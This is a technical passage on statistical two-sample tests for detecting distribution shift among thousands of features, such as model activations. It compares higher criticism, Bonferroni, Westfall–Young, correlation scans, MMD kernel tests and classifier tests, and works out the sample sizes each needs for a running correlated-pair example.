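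- r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Higher criticism detects shifts everywhere above this boundary and does not require β or r as inputs. For Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg, the second formula is the boundary for every β above 1/2, so they miss some detectable shifts when β is below 3/4. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, show that higher criticism is also optimal for a broad class of non-normal distributions.

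These results can require enormous numbers of tests. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, 1,000 tests in a million are shifted by about 1.2 standard errors. The expected excess at the best cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations, but HC typically reaches about 2.3 by chance. With ten billion tests and the same β and r, the excess would still be slightly smaller than the value HC typically reaches by chance. They also find that the smallest p-value can inflate HC when nothing has changed, so they recommend ignoring p-values below 1/d.

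Higher criticism (HC) is also not the best choice for a fully dense shift. In the example where all 4,096 features move, the excess is at most about 2.1 standard deviations at any cut-off, compared with 2.5 for the sum of squares. HC also needs a higher threshold because it takes the largest excess across many cut-offs.

A simpler way to cover both cases is to run a sum test and a maximum test and combine their p-values. *High-Dimensional Tests for Elliptical Models via Radial–Directional Dependence* (2026) does this with the Cauchy combination,

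T = ½ tan(π(½ − p_sum)) + ½ tan(π(½ − p_max)),

which gives a combined p-value of ½ − arctan(T)/π. If the maximum test gives 0.001 and the sum test 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.002. Including a test that turns out to be uninformative thus roughly doubles the p-value, a small price for not having to guess the kind of shift. In the simulations of *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026), which concern regression, sum-type tests lost considerable power when few coefficients were nonzero, whereas a Cauchy combination did well in both the sparse and the dense case.

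None of these methods helps with the correlated-pair example, because they only combine per-feature p-values.

### When features are correlated

The Bonferroni correction loses little power when the tests are independent, but it can lose a lot when features are correlated, because the false alarms tend to occur together. Suppose that 4,096 features consist of 64 groups of 64 identical features. There are only 64 different tests, so a level of about 0.05/64 would be enough. Bonferroni uses 0.05/4,096, which makes the overall false-alarm rate about 0.08% instead of 5%. For the KS test, this stricter level raises the required number of points by about half.

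Real features are rarely exact copies, and nobody knows the "effective" number of tests in advance. The Westfall–Young method, which doesn't require an estimate of it, is the permutation test described earlier with the smallest per-feature p-value as its statistic. Each shuffle keeps the 4,096 values in a data point together, which preserves the correlations between features, so the threshold accounts for them. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, this threshold approaches the best that any method with a single common threshold could use. The proof assumes that the tests fall into many independent blocks, that no block is too large and that few features have shifted. The result covers only the threshold, so a different statistic, such as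 a sum of squares, may still have more power.

The method also needs fewer shuffles. An operator who computed a separate permutation p-value for each feature and then applied Bonferroni would need at least 81,919 shuffles before any p-value could be as low as 0.05/4,096. With the smallest p-value as the statistic, 999 shuffles are enough.

Cai and Hu (2026), in *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics*, measured how much power Bonferroni loses when features are correlated. They simulated two samples of 200 points with 20 features each. They drew normal variables with the same correlation between every pair, which they call the latent correlation, and transformed them to a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1). In the second sample, they shifted the mean of one feature by 0.15 standard deviations. They tested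 each feature using MMD, the similarity-based statistic mentioned earlier, and took the largest of the 20 results.

Cai and Hu set the threshold for this maximum both with a Bonferroni correction and with a bootstrap. The bootstrap gives each data point a random weight and uses the same weights for all 20 features, so the simulated maxima reflect the correlations between features. The table shows the share of 500 runs in which each version detected the shift at level 0.05.

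| Latent correlation | Bootstrap | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| 0.8 | 31.0% | 18.8% |

The bootstrap had a clear advantage only at the highest correlation, where Bonferroni's false-alarm rate was 2.8% instead of the permitted 5%, and the bootstrap's was 4.4%. A threshold computed from the true joint distribution gave 30.8% power there, so having to estimate the dependence did not reduce the bootstrap's power. When the shift was 0.45 standard deviations, every version detected it in essentially every run.

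The bootstrap was less reliable with small, skewed samples. Its false-alarm rate was 9.4% with 100 points per sample, log-normal features and a latent correlation of 0.5. The experiment also has only 20 features, far fewer than a layer of a language model. Cai and Hu applied MMD to one feature at a time, so this version cannot detect a shift that leaves each feature's marginal distribution unchanged. Their theory also covers blocks of several features, where MMD can respond to changes in dependence within a block.

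### Scanning every pair

Looking for changes in dependence directly also requires many tests. In the correlated-pair example, an operator could compare all 8,386,560 pairwise feature correlations across the two samples, but with so many, some will be large by chance. With 77 points, the largest sample correlation among 4,096 independent features is typically above 0.5. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) derives how this maximum behaves as the numbers of features and points grow.

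The calculation is easiest with Fisher's transformation, which replaces a sample correlation r by ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For normal data, the result is approximately normal with variance 1/(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. A correlation of 0 becomes 0 and one of 0.8 becomes 1.10. With n points in each sample, the difference has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)). Dividing a level of 0.05 among all the pairs puts the threshold at about 5.8 standard errors, so 80% power requires

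n = 3 + 2 × ((5.82 + 0.84)/1.10)², or about 77 points in each sample.

The earlier figure of 90 points gives just over 90% power. If the reference sample is very large, a window of about 40 points is enough for 80% power. Testing only the right pair would take about 16 points in each sample, so searching more than 8 million pairs increases the required sample size only about fivefold. The normal approximation is less accurate this far into the tail, so it would be safer to set the threshold from the permutation distribution of the largest difference.

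Fisher's formula also depends on the features being normal. *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery in High-Dimensional and Sparse Settings*, published in 2013, introduced an alternative that its abstract calls "especially powerful against sparse alternatives". According to *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016), it computes, for each pair of features i and j,

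M_ij = (s_ij − s′_ij)² / (θ_ij/n + θ′_ij/m),

where s_ij and s′_ij are the covariances in the two samples, and θ_ij and θ′_ij estimate from the data how much the products behind them vary. The test compares the largest M_ij with 4 ln d − ln ln d plus a constant that depends on α. For 4,096 features and α = 0.05, the threshold is 33.9. Its square root is 5.8, so the test is about as strict as Bonferroni over all pairs. It would need roughly 180 points per sample to detect the correlated pair with 80% power, more than double the figure for Fisher's method.

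The choice between a maximum and a sum matters even more for pairs than for single features. Summing the squared differences over all pairs would require about 17,000 points per sample to detect the one altered correlation. But if a shift changes thousands of correlations slightly, the sum can detect it when the maximum does not. *Adaptive L-tests for high dimensional independence* (2026) compromises by summing only the k largest correlations to test whether features are independent. For comparing two covariance matrices, *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (2025) combines two statistics to detect both sparse and dense changes. *Multi-level Thresholding Test for High Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) tries many thresholds, much as higher criticism does, to detect differences that are few and small.

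Bonferroni can lose power unnecessarily here too, since pairs that share a feature may give correlated results. In another of Cai and Hu's simulations, 200 pairs all shared one feature, and the other features had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The task was to detect that five of the 200 covariances were no longer zero. With 500 points, the bootstrap had 62.2% power. Bonferroni had 33.6% power and a false-alarm rate of only 0.8%.

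However, a scan of correlations cannot detect a parity constraint on three features, whatever the correction or threshold. A scan of all triples could, and the extra tests would reduce power only slightly, because dividing the significance level among 11.4 billion triples raises the threshold only from 5.8 to 6.9 standard errors. The main obstacle is computation, which grows quickly for constraints on more features. The same 4,096 features form about 11.7 trillion groups of four and nearly 10 quadrillion groups of five.

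## Kernel tests and what they lose as dimension grows

Kernel tests compare whole data points, so they do not have to scan groups of features one by one. With enough data they detect any change in the joint distribution, including a parity constraint. But to detect the correlated pair among 4,096 features, they need about 2.9 million points in each sample with the usual settings, compared with 77 for a scan of correlations.

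### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two data points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the points. Identical points have similarity 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows beyond γ, the bandwidth. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

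MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

Here E is an average, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

To estimate MMD² from samples of n and m points, an operator averages over pairs of data points and leaves out the similarity of each point with itself:

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − (2/(nm)) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

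This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated samples, so it is about as likely to be negative as positive when the distribution hasn't changed. A permutation test can set the threshold for detecting a shift.

The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition, which *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) sets out in full. The MMD is the largest difference between P and Q in the average of any function from a family that the kernel determines. In the correlated-pair example, a function that is high when features 1 and 2 have the same sign and low otherwise would show a difference.

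A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of its square. The energy distance works without a kernel or a bandwidth. It is

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

and it too is zero only when the distributions are the same.

Most users set the bandwidth γ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is called the median heuristic. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) notes that no theory explained when this heuristic works well.

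### The correlated pair on its own

Suppose first that the data contain only features 1 and 2. Let γ² = 4, which is the average squared distance between two points from P. Two independent points from P then have an average similarity of 0.5000. For two points from Q, whose features have a correlation of 0.8, the average is 0.5455, and for one point from each it is 0.5103. This gives

MMD² = 0.5000 + 0.5455 − 2 × 0.5103 = 0.025.

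The value is positive although neither marginal has changed. As the samples grow, the estimate approaches 0.025 and the threshold shrinks towards zero, so the test eventually detects the shift. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, call this property universal consistency, meaning that for any two different distributions, the power approaches 1 as the samples grow. Here, about 80 points per sample are enough for 80% power, whereas the power of a per-feature test would stay at 5% with any number of points.

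Universal consistency holds at 4,096 features too, but it assumes a fixed number of features and unlimited data, so an operator can't use it to work out how many points the test will need.

### Estimation error and power

Kernel tests had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues trace part of that reputation to a confusion between estimating MMD² and testing whether it is zero. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the bound on that error is the same for two features as for 4,096. People took this to mean that the tests would not get worse as dimension grows either.

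The correlated-pair example shows why that does not follow. With all 4,096 features and the median heuristic, the true MMD² is about 0.000000014. An estimate that is off by a millionth has a small absolute error, but it cannot show whether the true value is zero, and always returning zero regardless of the data would give an even smaller error.

Claims about power also depend on how the shift changes as features are added. Suppose that in one dimension, P is a standard normal distribution and Q is the same distribution with its mean moved by 1. In d dimensions, a researcher could move the mean of only the first feature by 1, or of every feature by 1. Reddi and colleagues found each choice in an earlier paper on MMD, and neither paper justified it. Power fell quickly with dimension when only one feature moved and barely fell when all of them did.

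They propose holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q constant as dimension grows, because this divergence limits how well any test can distinguish the two. They call such shifts "fair" alternatives. Moving one feature by 1 is fair, but moving all of them is not, because each added feature makes the problem easier. The correlated pair is also fair, because its KL divergence is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 however many unchanged features surround it.

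In simulations with fair shifts, power fell as the dimension rose for every bandwidth tested, both when one feature's mean moved and when one feature's variance quadrupled. A related distance-based test of independence also lost power as the dimension rose when the number of nonzero correlations was fixed.

Even an ideal test can lose power as dimension grows while the KL divergence stays constant, because searching more features for the change takes more data, as in the scan of correlations. A kernel test loses much more power.

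To explain it, Reddi and colleagues calculated MMD² itself. For standard normal data whose mean moves by a vector δ, and with the Gaussian kernel as written above, the calculation gives

MMD² ≈ 2‖δ‖² / (γ² (1 + 4/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

With the median heuristic, γ² is about 2d, so the factor in brackets approaches a constant, e, and MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/d. This is the best case, because a much smaller bandwidth makes the factor grow exponentially and a much larger one makes the 1/γ² in front smaller than necessary. For a change in the variance of a single feature, MMD² shrinks as 1/d² even with the median heuristic. With Laplace-distributed data and a Laplace kernel, the heuristic makes MMD² shrink exponentially, while a bandwidth proportional to d keeps the decline at 1/d.

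These figures are suggestive, but they measure only the signal. The random variation in the estimate also shrinks as features are added, so power depends on which shrinks faster.

### Why distances hide dependence

In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are about the same distance apart. For two points from P in two dimensions, the squared distance averages 4 with a standard deviation of 4. In 4,096 dimensions, it averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181, or 2.2% of the average. This happens because the squared distance is a sum of thousands of independent contributions, and their random variations mostly cancel out.

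Over such a narrow range, the curve of the Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line. Let s be the squared distance divided by d, which is close to 2. With γ² = 2d, the kernel is exp(−s/2), and its Taylor expansion around 2 is

exp(−s/2) = e⁻¹ [1 − (s − 2)/2 + (s − 2)²/8 − …].

The linear term contains s, the average of (x_i − y_i)² over features, so its expected value depends only on the marginals. Dependence between features first enters through the squared term, where contributions from different features multiply each other. But this term is tiny, because (s − 2)² is typically about 0.002, and the correlated pair barely changes it. The variance of the squared distance is only 0.03% higher for two points from Q than for two points from P.

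*Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) formalizes this reasoning in a theorem about permutation tests that use the energy distance or MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel. The theorem applies when the number of features grows without limit while the sample sizes either stay fixed or grow much more slowly.

If a shift preserves the marginals, the power of each of these tests ends up no higher than the false-alarm rate when the sample sizes grow slowly, and approaches a limit below 1 when they stay fixed. That limit is also no higher than the false-alarm rate if the squared changes in covariance, summed over the whole matrix, are small relative to d. For the correlated pair, this sum is 1.28, while d is 4,096.

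The tests can miss even changes in the marginals. Zhu and Shao show that they mainly detect differences in the features' means and total variance. In one simulation with samples of 70 and 30 points, some of the 500 features changed from a standard normal distribution to values of −1 or 1 with equal probability, which has the same mean and variance. The Gaussian, Laplace and energy-distance tests had little power no matter how many features changed. A per-feature KS test is designed to detect this kind of difference.

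One remedy for this problem is to replace the straight-line distance with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences |x_i − y_i|. The energy distance then becomes a sum of one-feature energy distances. This sum is zero whenever the marginals match, so the test misses changes in dependence alone. That is a drawback in low dimension, but in high dimension the usual distance has lost most of its sensitivity to dependence anyway, and the L1 version gains power against every kind of marginal change. It was the only test in the coin-toss simulation whose power grew with the number of changed features. It also did best on two of three real datasets, one of earthquake records and one of the electricity use of kitchen appliances. All the tests had high power on the third, which contained spectra of fruit purees.

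Zhu and Shao therefore recommend checking the marginals with an L1 test before looking for changes in dependence. They also simulated changes in dependence, using a Q made of coin flips. In one simulation the coins came in pairs where each coin determined the other, and in another they came in triples where two coins determined the third. As the theory predicts, the distance-based tests lost substantial power on the pairs and detected the triples no more often than their false-alarm rate.

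### How much data each kind of change requires

Neither of Zhu and Shao's settings covers an operator with many data points. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, extended the Taylor expansion to larger samples. Each further term is sensitive to a more complicated property of the distribution but is also smaller, so detecting it above the noise takes more data. Yan and Zhang describe the distribution through its moments. The first moments are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, the third involve products of three features, and so on.

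Let N = n + m be the total number of points. The table shows what a kernel test mainly detects when N grows more slowly than a given power of the number of features.

| N grows more slowly than | Differences the test detects | This power for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| √d | Means and total variance | 64 |
| d^(3/2) | Means and covariances | 262,144 |
| d^(7/2) | The first four moments | about 4.4 trillion |

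In general, when the sample size grows more slowly than d^(2r − 5/2), for r of 2 or more, the test detects differences in the first 2(r − 1) moments. These are growth rates, and the last column only indicates the scale, so a test does not suddenly become sensitive to covariances at 65 points.

The second line also states a limit and not a guarantee. Whether the test detects a given change in covariance depends on its size, which enters through the formula

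T₁ = 2 f″(τ) ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² / d².

Here f is the kernel as a function of s, τ is the value around which s concentrates, and ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is the sum of squared differences between the two covariance matrices. If the means and the total variance are unchanged, T₁ is the leading part of MMD².

In simulations, the measured power closely followed the predictions. One simulation used 50 features with mean 1 and variance 1, normally distributed in one sample and Poisson-distributed in the other. These distributions first differ in their third moments. The kernel test's power stayed near the false-alarm rate while N was small compared with 50^(3/2), or about 350. Per-feature KS tests would have needed fewer than 100 points per sample to distinguish the two distributions. Saying that a kernel test detects "any difference between distributions" can therefore be misleading in practice.

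### The correlated pair among 4,096 features

Yan and Zhang's formulas give a sample size for the running example. With γ² = 2d, which is what the median heuristic chooses almost exactly, f″(τ) is e⁻¹/4. The covariance matrices differ by 0.8 in two entries, so ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² = 2ρ² and

MMD² ≈ e⁻¹ρ²/d² = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

A direct calculation from the definition of MMD gives the same value. When nothing has changed, the estimate has a standard deviation of about e⁻¹√8/(n√d) with n points in each sample. At level 0.05, 80% power requires the true value to be 2.49 standard deviations, so

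n = 2.49 × √8 × d^(3/2)/ρ², or about 2.9 million points.

The two correlated features alone required a sample of about 80, so adding 4,094 features that do not change multiplies the required sample size by roughly 36,000.

The required sample size depends heavily on how many features the shift involves. If all 4,096 features form pairs with correlation 0.8, MMD² is 2,048 times as large, and the same formula gives a required sample of about 1,400 points, or about 1,500 after allowing for the extra variance that the correlations create. When every feature is paired, the required sample grows with √d instead of d^(3/2). These growth rates match the two boundaries in Yan and Zhang's table. The KL divergence is also much larger, at about 1,046 for all the pairs compared with 0.51 for one, which makes the shift far easier to detect.

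The same calculation works for other shifts. In the table, a parity triple is three normal features whose product is always positive, and the mean shift is the dense one from the earlier comparison of Bonferroni and the sum of squares.

| Shift among 4,096 features | Points per sample for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Every mean moves by about 0.011 standard deviations | 1,000 |
| All features form correlated pairs | 1,500 |
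| One correlated pair | 2.9 million |
| 1,365 parity triples | 21 million |
| One parity triple | 29 billion |

A kernel test does detect parity constraints in principle, but 29 billion points is not a realistic window.

MMD needs 2.9 million points, while summing the squared differences of all correlations needs about 17,000. Both statistics add up evidence over every pair of features, but MMD needs more points because it also contains a linear term, which measures differences in the means. The means have not changed, but the 4,096 sample averages still differ slightly by chance, and these random differences are much larger than the contribution from covariances.

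Rotating the features, which let KS tests detect this shift, does not help MMD. A rotation preserves every distance between points, so the MMD estimate stays the same.

### What kernel tests do well

The linear term that hides the correlated pair makes MMD a good test for differences in means. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) found that when distributions differ only in their means, MMD and the energy distance have the same power in high dimension as tests designed only for means. They call this a "free lunch" because MMD and the energy distance can also detect other differences. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, no test can do better against mean shifts in general.

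This agrees with the table's result for the dense mean shift, where MMD and the sum-of-squares test both need about 1,000 points. It also means that MMD, like the sum-of-squares test, is weak against sparse shifts.

MMD is worse at detecting changes in spread than shifts in mean, even when the change in spread affects every feature. In *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, Song and Chen (2020) drew two samples of 50 points with 50 correlated normal features. MMD had 91.2% power to detect a shift of 0.21 in every mean. Adding a 4% increase in every variance lowered the power to 88.6%, although the distributions now differed in two ways. When the means stayed the same and every variance rose by 10%, power was 7.1%, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

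This happens because terms in MMD² offset each other. Points from the wider distribution are far apart, so their average similarity is lower than the average similarity between points from different samples. Points from the narrower distribution are close together, so their average similarity is higher. MMD² adds the two within-sample averages, so the low one offsets the high one.

Song and Chen address this by measuring how far each within-sample average departs from its expected value under shuffling, then combining the two departures so that opposite signs no longer cancel. Their test had much higher power against changes in spread and similar power against changes in means. It would probably help little with the correlated pair, which leaves the total spread of the data unchanged.

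### Choosing and combining bandwidths

Ramdas and colleagues proved that, for differences in means, the power of the Gaussian kernel test stays the same for bandwidths larger than the median heuristic's choice. As the bandwidth increases, MMD² and its noise shrink in the same proportion.

A smaller bandwidth can help detect differences in covariance. Yan and Zhang show that the signal-to-noise ratio of the Gaussian kernel is proportional to 1/γ² for bandwidths γ of the same order as the median distance. A narrower kernel curves more over the range where the distances lie, which gives the squared term more weight. The energy distance has no bandwidth, and its ratio is half that of the Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic, so it would need about 5.8 million points to detect the correlated pair.

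A direct calculation for normal data, which goes beyond the range of that result, shows how much a narrower kernel could reduce the required sample. The median distance in the example is about 90. With a bandwidth of about 13, the required sample falls from 2.9 million to about 95,000 points. It rises again to roughly 180,000 with a bandwidth of 9, and with 4.5 the test is useless because a few unusually close pairs of points dominate the averages.

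At the best bandwidth, MMD² is below 10⁻²⁶, far smaller than with the median heuristic, yet the test is about 30 times as efficient. The size of MMD² is therefore a poor guide to how much power remains, even though MMD² shrinks as power falls in Reddi and colleagues' calculations.

An operator does not know the best bandwidth in advance, since it depends on the shift. One solution is to use several. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya compute MMD² with r different kernels, put the results in a vector v and combine them as

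vᵀ S⁻¹ v,

where S estimates how the r values vary together when nothing has changed. The matrix puts the values on a common scale and avoids counting the same evidence twice. In their simulations, this combination outperformed single kernels with the median heuristic across a range of shifts and dimensions. It could also tell handwritten digits apart under much heavier noise. The software behind *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) takes a similar approach, with an aggregated MMD test that uses ten bandwidths.

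Aggregation protects against a badly chosen bandwidth, but it cannot do much better than its best kernel. For the correlated pair, the set of kernels would have to include bandwidths near a seventh of the median distance, and the test would still need on the order of 100,000 points. Another option is to train the kernel on part of the data, which leaves fewer points for the test.

### Reweighting the kernel's directions

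A kernel implicitly turns each data point into a long list of new features, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two samples' average lists. For a Gaussian kernel with a large bandwidth, the list is approximately the original features, then products of two features, then products of three. The weights fall rapidly from each group to the next, which suggests changing them.

Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, keep the leading directions, which the data determine most reliably, and discard the noisier ones. They report higher power than existing MMD tests, particularly with many features or samples of unequal size. But in the correlated-pair example, the 4,096 leading directions are essentially the original features. The signal is in the product of features 1 and 2, which is one of more than 8 million directions with much lower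 weights, so truncation would tend to remove it.

Normalization instead divides the squared difference along each direction by the variance in that direction, so that a small but unusual difference can count as much as a large one. In *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD*, Lacroix, Michel and colleagues (2026) do this for the leading T directions:

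D² = (nm/(n + m)) Σ_t (difference along direction t)² / λ_t,

where λ_t is the variance within the samples along direction t. For large samples, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with T degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. With 50 points in each sample, that approximation is already unreliable, so the researchers derive a threshold that accounts for the sample size. They also choose T from the data, without setting part of the data aside. The resulting test is slightly conservative but has competitive power.

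Normalization should help when a shift occurs along a direction that normally varies little. It helps less when the shift alters one pair among thousands of equally variable features. Samples of n and m points determine at most n + m directions, and the product of that pair is unlikely to be among them. The theory of Lacroix and colleagues also requires the λ_t to be distinct. The running example violates this condition because its 4,096 features are interchangeable under P. Real features usually have unequal variances, so the condition is less of a problem for them.

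Other work reduces the computation that kernel tests need. Gao and Shao standardize MMD so that its threshold comes from a normal distribution and no shuffling is needed. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee, 2025) also gets its threshold from a normal distribution, using a modified statistic that takes even less computation but has slightly less power. These savings make larger samples practical, but comparing all pairs among two samples of 2.9 million points each would still take about 17 trillion similarity calculations.

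### Building distances from small groups of features

A more direct remedy is to keep the unchanged features from masking the changed ones. Zhu and Shao describe a class of metrics by Chakraborty and Zhang that compares low-dimensional marginals, meaning the joint distributions of small groups of features. The L1 distance does this for single features. With larger groups, the metric can also respond to changes in dependence within a group.

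An operator could divide the 4,096 features into 2,048 pairs, compute the two-dimensional MMD² for each pair and add the results. If features 1 and 2 are in the same pair, about 2,900 points per sample are enough for 80% power, a thousandth of what ordinary MMD requires. The sum requires fewer points because distances in two dimensions vary widely enough for the kernel's curvature to matter. Taking the largest of the 2,048 results, as Cai and Hu do with their blocks, would work even better if only one pair has changed.

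However, if the operator forms the pairs at random, features 1 and 2 have only a 1 in 4,095 chance of ending up together. If they are in different pairs, the shift does not affect the sum. Grouping therefore works best when the operator knows something about which features belong together, such as neighboring pixels or columns from the same source. Without such knowledge, the operator has to scan all pairs. A two-dimensional MMD for each pair would detect changes that a scan of correlations cannot, such as extreme values that start to occur together, but it would need more data and computation.

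### When the theorems apply

The high-dimensional results depend on distances being nearly constant, which requires the features to vary mostly independently. Zhu and Shao assume weak dependence. Their conditions hold, for example, if each feature depends only on its neighbors in some ordering and the number of neighbors is small compared with √d. When the sample sizes n and m also grow, the product of n, m and the number of neighbors must be small compared with d.

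Yan and Zhang assume that each data point is a linear mixture of independent variables without very heavy tails. They also require the total variance to grow in proportion to d while the variance in any single direction stays bounded, so the variance must be spread over many directions. Independent features meet this requirement, as do features whose correlations fade quickly along a sequence, but features that all share one common influence do not.

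Suppose every pair among 4,096 normal features has a correlation of 0.5. One direction accounts for half of the total variance, and the squared distance between two points has a standard deviation of about 70% of its average, compared with 2.2% for independent features. The kernel is no longer close to a straight line over that range, so its higher-order terms matter again. MMD can respond to complicated changes along the dominant direction much as it would in low dimension, but a change confined to two minor features may remain just as hard to detect. Determining whether model activations are closer to this case or to independent features requires measurements.

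Gao and Shao show, without assuming a linear mixture, that MMD can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features when the dimension d is only moderately high relative to the sample size. For differences in third moments, their conditions require the sample size to grow faster than d^3. Yan and Zhang make stricter assumptions about the data and find that growth in proportion to d^(3/2) can be enough.

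## Classifier tests and trained kernels

An ordinary kernel test gives all 4,096 features equal weight, so it needs about 2.9 million points per sample to detect one correlated pair. An operator can instead use part of the data to learn which features matter and run the test on the rest. They can do this by training a classifier to tell the reference sample from the window, or by training the kernel itself. Finding the correlated pair is the hard part, since a classifier given the pair can detect the shift with about 40 points.

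### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the test in five steps:

1. Label every point in the reference sample 0 and every point in the window 1.
2. Shuffle the labeled points and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Reject P = Q if the accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

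If P = Q and the samples are the same size, the features carry no information about the labels, so any classifier has a 50% chance of labeling a held-out point correctly. The number of correct labels then follows a binomial distribution. With 1,000 held-out points, a test at level 0.05 rejects when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%. This threshold is valid for any classifier, even a badly trained one, because the classifier was not trained on the held-out points. It is not valid for training accuracy, because a flexible classifier can memorize the training labels.

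Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out points in total. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximate power

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution curve of the standard normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a test at level 0.05. Solving for n gives the number of held-out points needed for 80% power:

| True accuracy | Held-out points, both samples together |
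|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 69% | 40 |

If the classifier's accuracy is half as far above 50%, detecting the shift takes roughly four times as many test points. Training on more data usually raises the accuracy but leaves fewer points for testing. A flexible classifier can learn complicated differences that a simple one may miss, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for the test.

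The test also helps people investigate an alarm. An accuracy of 60% is easier to interpret than an MMD² of 0.00003, and the points that the classifier labels most confidently show where the distributions differ. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with only 20 hidden units to compare papers on five pairs of topics from a machine-learning conference. The test detected the difference in every run for every pair, with between 138 and 394 held-out papers.

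### Why linear classifiers miss changes in dependence

Logistic regression is a common choice of classifier because it is fast and easy to interpret. It computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x + b, and converts it into a probability that the point came from the window. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

Consider the classifier with w = 0 and b = 0, which gives every point a probability of 50%. With equal numbers of points from P and Q, the slope of the expected loss with respect to w at this position is

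¼ (E_P[x] − E_Q[x]).

If the two distributions have the same means, the slope of the loss is zero when logistic regression predicts 50% for every point. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so it is at its minimum where the slope is zero. With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore learns this prediction.

A marginal-preserving shift leaves every mean unchanged, so this result applies to all such shifts, including the correlated pair and the parity constraint. It also applies to linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activation vectors. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has the same weakness because it draws its boundary from the difference between the sample means. In simulations by Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), reported in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, an LDA test had power against shifts in the mean, but in every other example its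 power was no better than its false-alarm rate.

These classifiers fail partly because of how they choose their boundary, since some linear rules do detect the correlated pair. After the shift, the difference between features 1 and 2, divided by √2, has a variance of 0.2 instead of 1. A rule that assigns a point to the window whenever this quantity is below 0.63 is correct about 59% of the time. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because, with equal means, any weight on the difference increases its expected loss.

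Logistic regression can detect a change in correlation if products of features are added to its input, because the change then shows up in an average. Here, the average of feature 1 times feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.8. But if the averages of the features, their squares and their pairwise products all stay the same, the best prediction is again 50% everywhere. Quadratic logistic regression therefore misses the parity constraint on three normal features, as well as extreme values that start to occur together without any change in correlation.

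### Finding the correlated pair

The best possible classifier assigns each point to the distribution under which it is more likely. For the correlated pair, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

0.511 − 0.889 (x₁² + x₂²) + 2.222 x₁x₂,

and the classifier chooses the window when this is positive. It is correct about 69% of the time. No classifier can do better, however much data it trains on, because the round cloud and the ellipse overlap. Checking only whether the two features have the same sign already gives 65%.

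At 69% accuracy, 40 held-out points are enough for 80% power if the classifier already uses the right pair out of 8,386,560. How much training data it needs to find that pair depends on how it searches.

Suppose the training step compares all pairwise correlations and keeps the pair that differs most between the samples. With 78 training points per sample, it picks the right pair about 90% of the time. Testing on another 28 points per sample then gives about 90% power if the fitted rule is close to the best one. The whole procedure has about 80% power with 106 points per sample, while testing the largest correlation difference directly needs 77 for the same power. The method remains practical despite needing more data because it assumes that only one pair matters.

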